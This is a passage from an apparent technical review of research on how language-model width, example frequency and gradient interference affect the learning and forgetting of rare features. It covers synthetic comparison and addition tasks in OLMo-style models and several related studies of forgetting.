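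The utility ranking alone can't explain the effect of the gap, because the ranking depends only on overall frequency. Some of the effect may come from limits on the size of each training step, since one step on a batch of 390 rare examples may move the encoder less than hundreds of steps with one rare example each would. But the losses measured between injections are direct evidence of forgetting.

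### New tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with the architecture of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of tasks they had made up.

| Model | Layers | Width (m) | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 20M | 16 | 192 | 8 |
| 300M | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
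| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 4B | 16 | 4,096 | 32 |

The four largest models have the same number of layers, so comparing them is a cleaner test of width than comparing models in the Pythia family, although the number of neurons and attention heads also grows. Lack of data probably doesn't explain why the smaller models fail, because with 210 billion training tokens, the 20M model had about 7,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 45 for the 4B model.

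Both tasks use 100 ordinary tokens with secret values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model receives two of these tokens and predicts a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In the addition task, it predicts the token whose value is their sum, wrapping around to 0 after 99. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half of which the researchers kept for testing.

Larger models learned rarer tasks. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task. With one example per batch, the larger models did better on the task at the same ordinary loss. The smaller models fell behind one by one, and their task losses levelled off at different values, so there was no single size at which models became able to learn the task. Even one example per batch is not very rare, since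 each training pair appears about ten times over 50,000 batches.

The larger models also did better on pairs they had never seen, so they weren't just memorising examples. On the addition task, only larger models trained with more frequent examples showed grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

The spacing of examples also affected task loss, which was higher when 100 examples went into every hundredth batch than when one went into every batch. With the 100-batch gap, larger models kept more of what they had learned than smaller ones.

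### Finding the task's features

The comparison task needs only one feature, a direction that orders the 100 tokens by value. Huang and colleagues found such a direction in the first layer of a model that had learned the task. When they replaced a token's position along it with another token's, the model gave the answer for the other token 96% of the time. The model therefore uses this direction to compare tokens. Larger models, and models that saw the task more often, represented the ordering better.

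In the addition task, a model can represent each value as a point on several circles, with the point going around each circle a different number of times as the value increases from 0 to 99. The researchers treated each number of turns as a separate feature. They counted a feature as present in a layer if it accounted for more than about 4% of the variation between average activations for different answers, which is twice what an even spread would give. They again found more features in larger models and when examples were more frequent.

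This count adds up all the layers, so a wave that persists through ten layers is counted ten times. It is good evidence that larger models represent a planted task more fully, but it isn't the number of distinct features, so dividing it by width wouldn't give packing density.

### Gradients in narrow and wide models

Huang and colleagues measured gradient interference in the first MLP layer, using the neurons with the largest gradients. They calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from all 10,000 comparison examples. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

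The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and almost exactly zero (±0.02) in the 1B model. When a batch did contain comparison examples, its full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 with the task in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. The signal from the task was therefore steadier in the larger model.

Taken at face value, the similarity of 0.10 means that ordinary text changed the 20M model's weights in a way that slightly helped the task on average. The large swings from batch to batch are a more likely cause of forgetting than this positive average. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity to random collisions.

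Width reduces such collisions even if the model doesn't organise its neurons any better. A first-layer neuron has 192 input weights in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. Chance similarities between random directions shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of weights per neuron, so for the same number of neurons they should be about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model. The measured spread of similarities is four or five times smaller, so much of the improvement may come from having more weights per neuron.

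### Two kinds of interference

Earlier sections described interference between features, in which a model reads one feature and picks up part of another. Features still overlap in a finished model, so this can happen every time the model runs. Gradients interfere only during training, when learning one thing changes weights that another depends on. In the synthetic encoder, training on common tasks can erase a rare feature even though the best solution has no overlap between features.

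*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a network can lose a feature. The feature can lose capacity because it fades or because its direction moves closer to those of other features. It can also keep its capacity but move to a direction that later layers no longer read correctly. Retraining those layers recovers the feature if it still has a full dimension. A test of the model's answers wouldn't distinguish a misread feature from one that has disappeared.

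In the toy model, a feature that is never active during a new task gets no gradient from that task, so its vector stays the same unless weight decay shrinks it. The synthetic encoder may therefore exaggerate forgetting, because its rare features are active on every example and updates from common tasks can always change them, while a rare feature in text is usually absent. Real models probably fall between the toy model and the encoder, because common and rare features depend on many of the same weights.

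The two kinds of interference can also combine. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a sequence of tasks with known features. Weakly represented features that overlapped heavily with others were the most likely to fade, while strong features survived despite their overlap. A model could therefore hold many features in superposition without forgetting them if each first becomes strong enough.

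### How much of the loss is due to limited room

Some evidence for the utility ranking does not depend on forgetting. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture on web text mixed with invented biographies. A 70M model memorized almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 20% of the text, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It began to improve steadily only when their share rose above 30%.

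Gu and colleagues argue that training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most. If so, training on fewer biographies should help, because each fact then appears more often and storing it reduces the loss more. When they tried this, the models memorized many more biographies in total. But capacity here means the total information a model can store, and these models vary in both width and depth, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width.

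*Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) varied width alone in image-recognition networks. It trained them on a long series of tasks in which some of 100 image classes appeared much more often than others. Making the network 16 times wider raised accuracy from 41% to 46% on the most common classes and from 15% to 32% on classes with a 1% to 10% chance of appearing in each task. Accuracy was still under 2% on classes with less than a 1% chance, so the extra width helped most with moderately rare classes.

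Besides retaining more of each example, larger models may also learn more from it. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted fictional facts into the training data of OLMo models. Each time a model saw a fact, it assigned that fact a higher probability, but the increase then faded. The immediate increase was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model.

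Models can also forget for reasons other than lack of room. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss and then trained them on new material. The larger models forgot less, but penalising changes to the models' predictions on their original kind of text had a much bigger effect than size and prevented most of the forgetting. With this penalty, only models close to their maximum capacity still had to give up old knowledge to gain new.

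The order of the training data can also keep a small network from learning features that it has room for. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers of different widths on randomly labelled data before the real task. Narrow networks ended up much worse at the real task than networks of the same width trained on it from the start, while wide networks recovered almost completely. The wide networks also used fewer of the same units for both tasks. Language models with a billion parameters had a higher final loss on English when they learned it after code, mathematics or another language than when they learned it from the start. Replacing 30% of the training updates with updates on the later English text, from the beginning of training, reduced this gap without widening the models.
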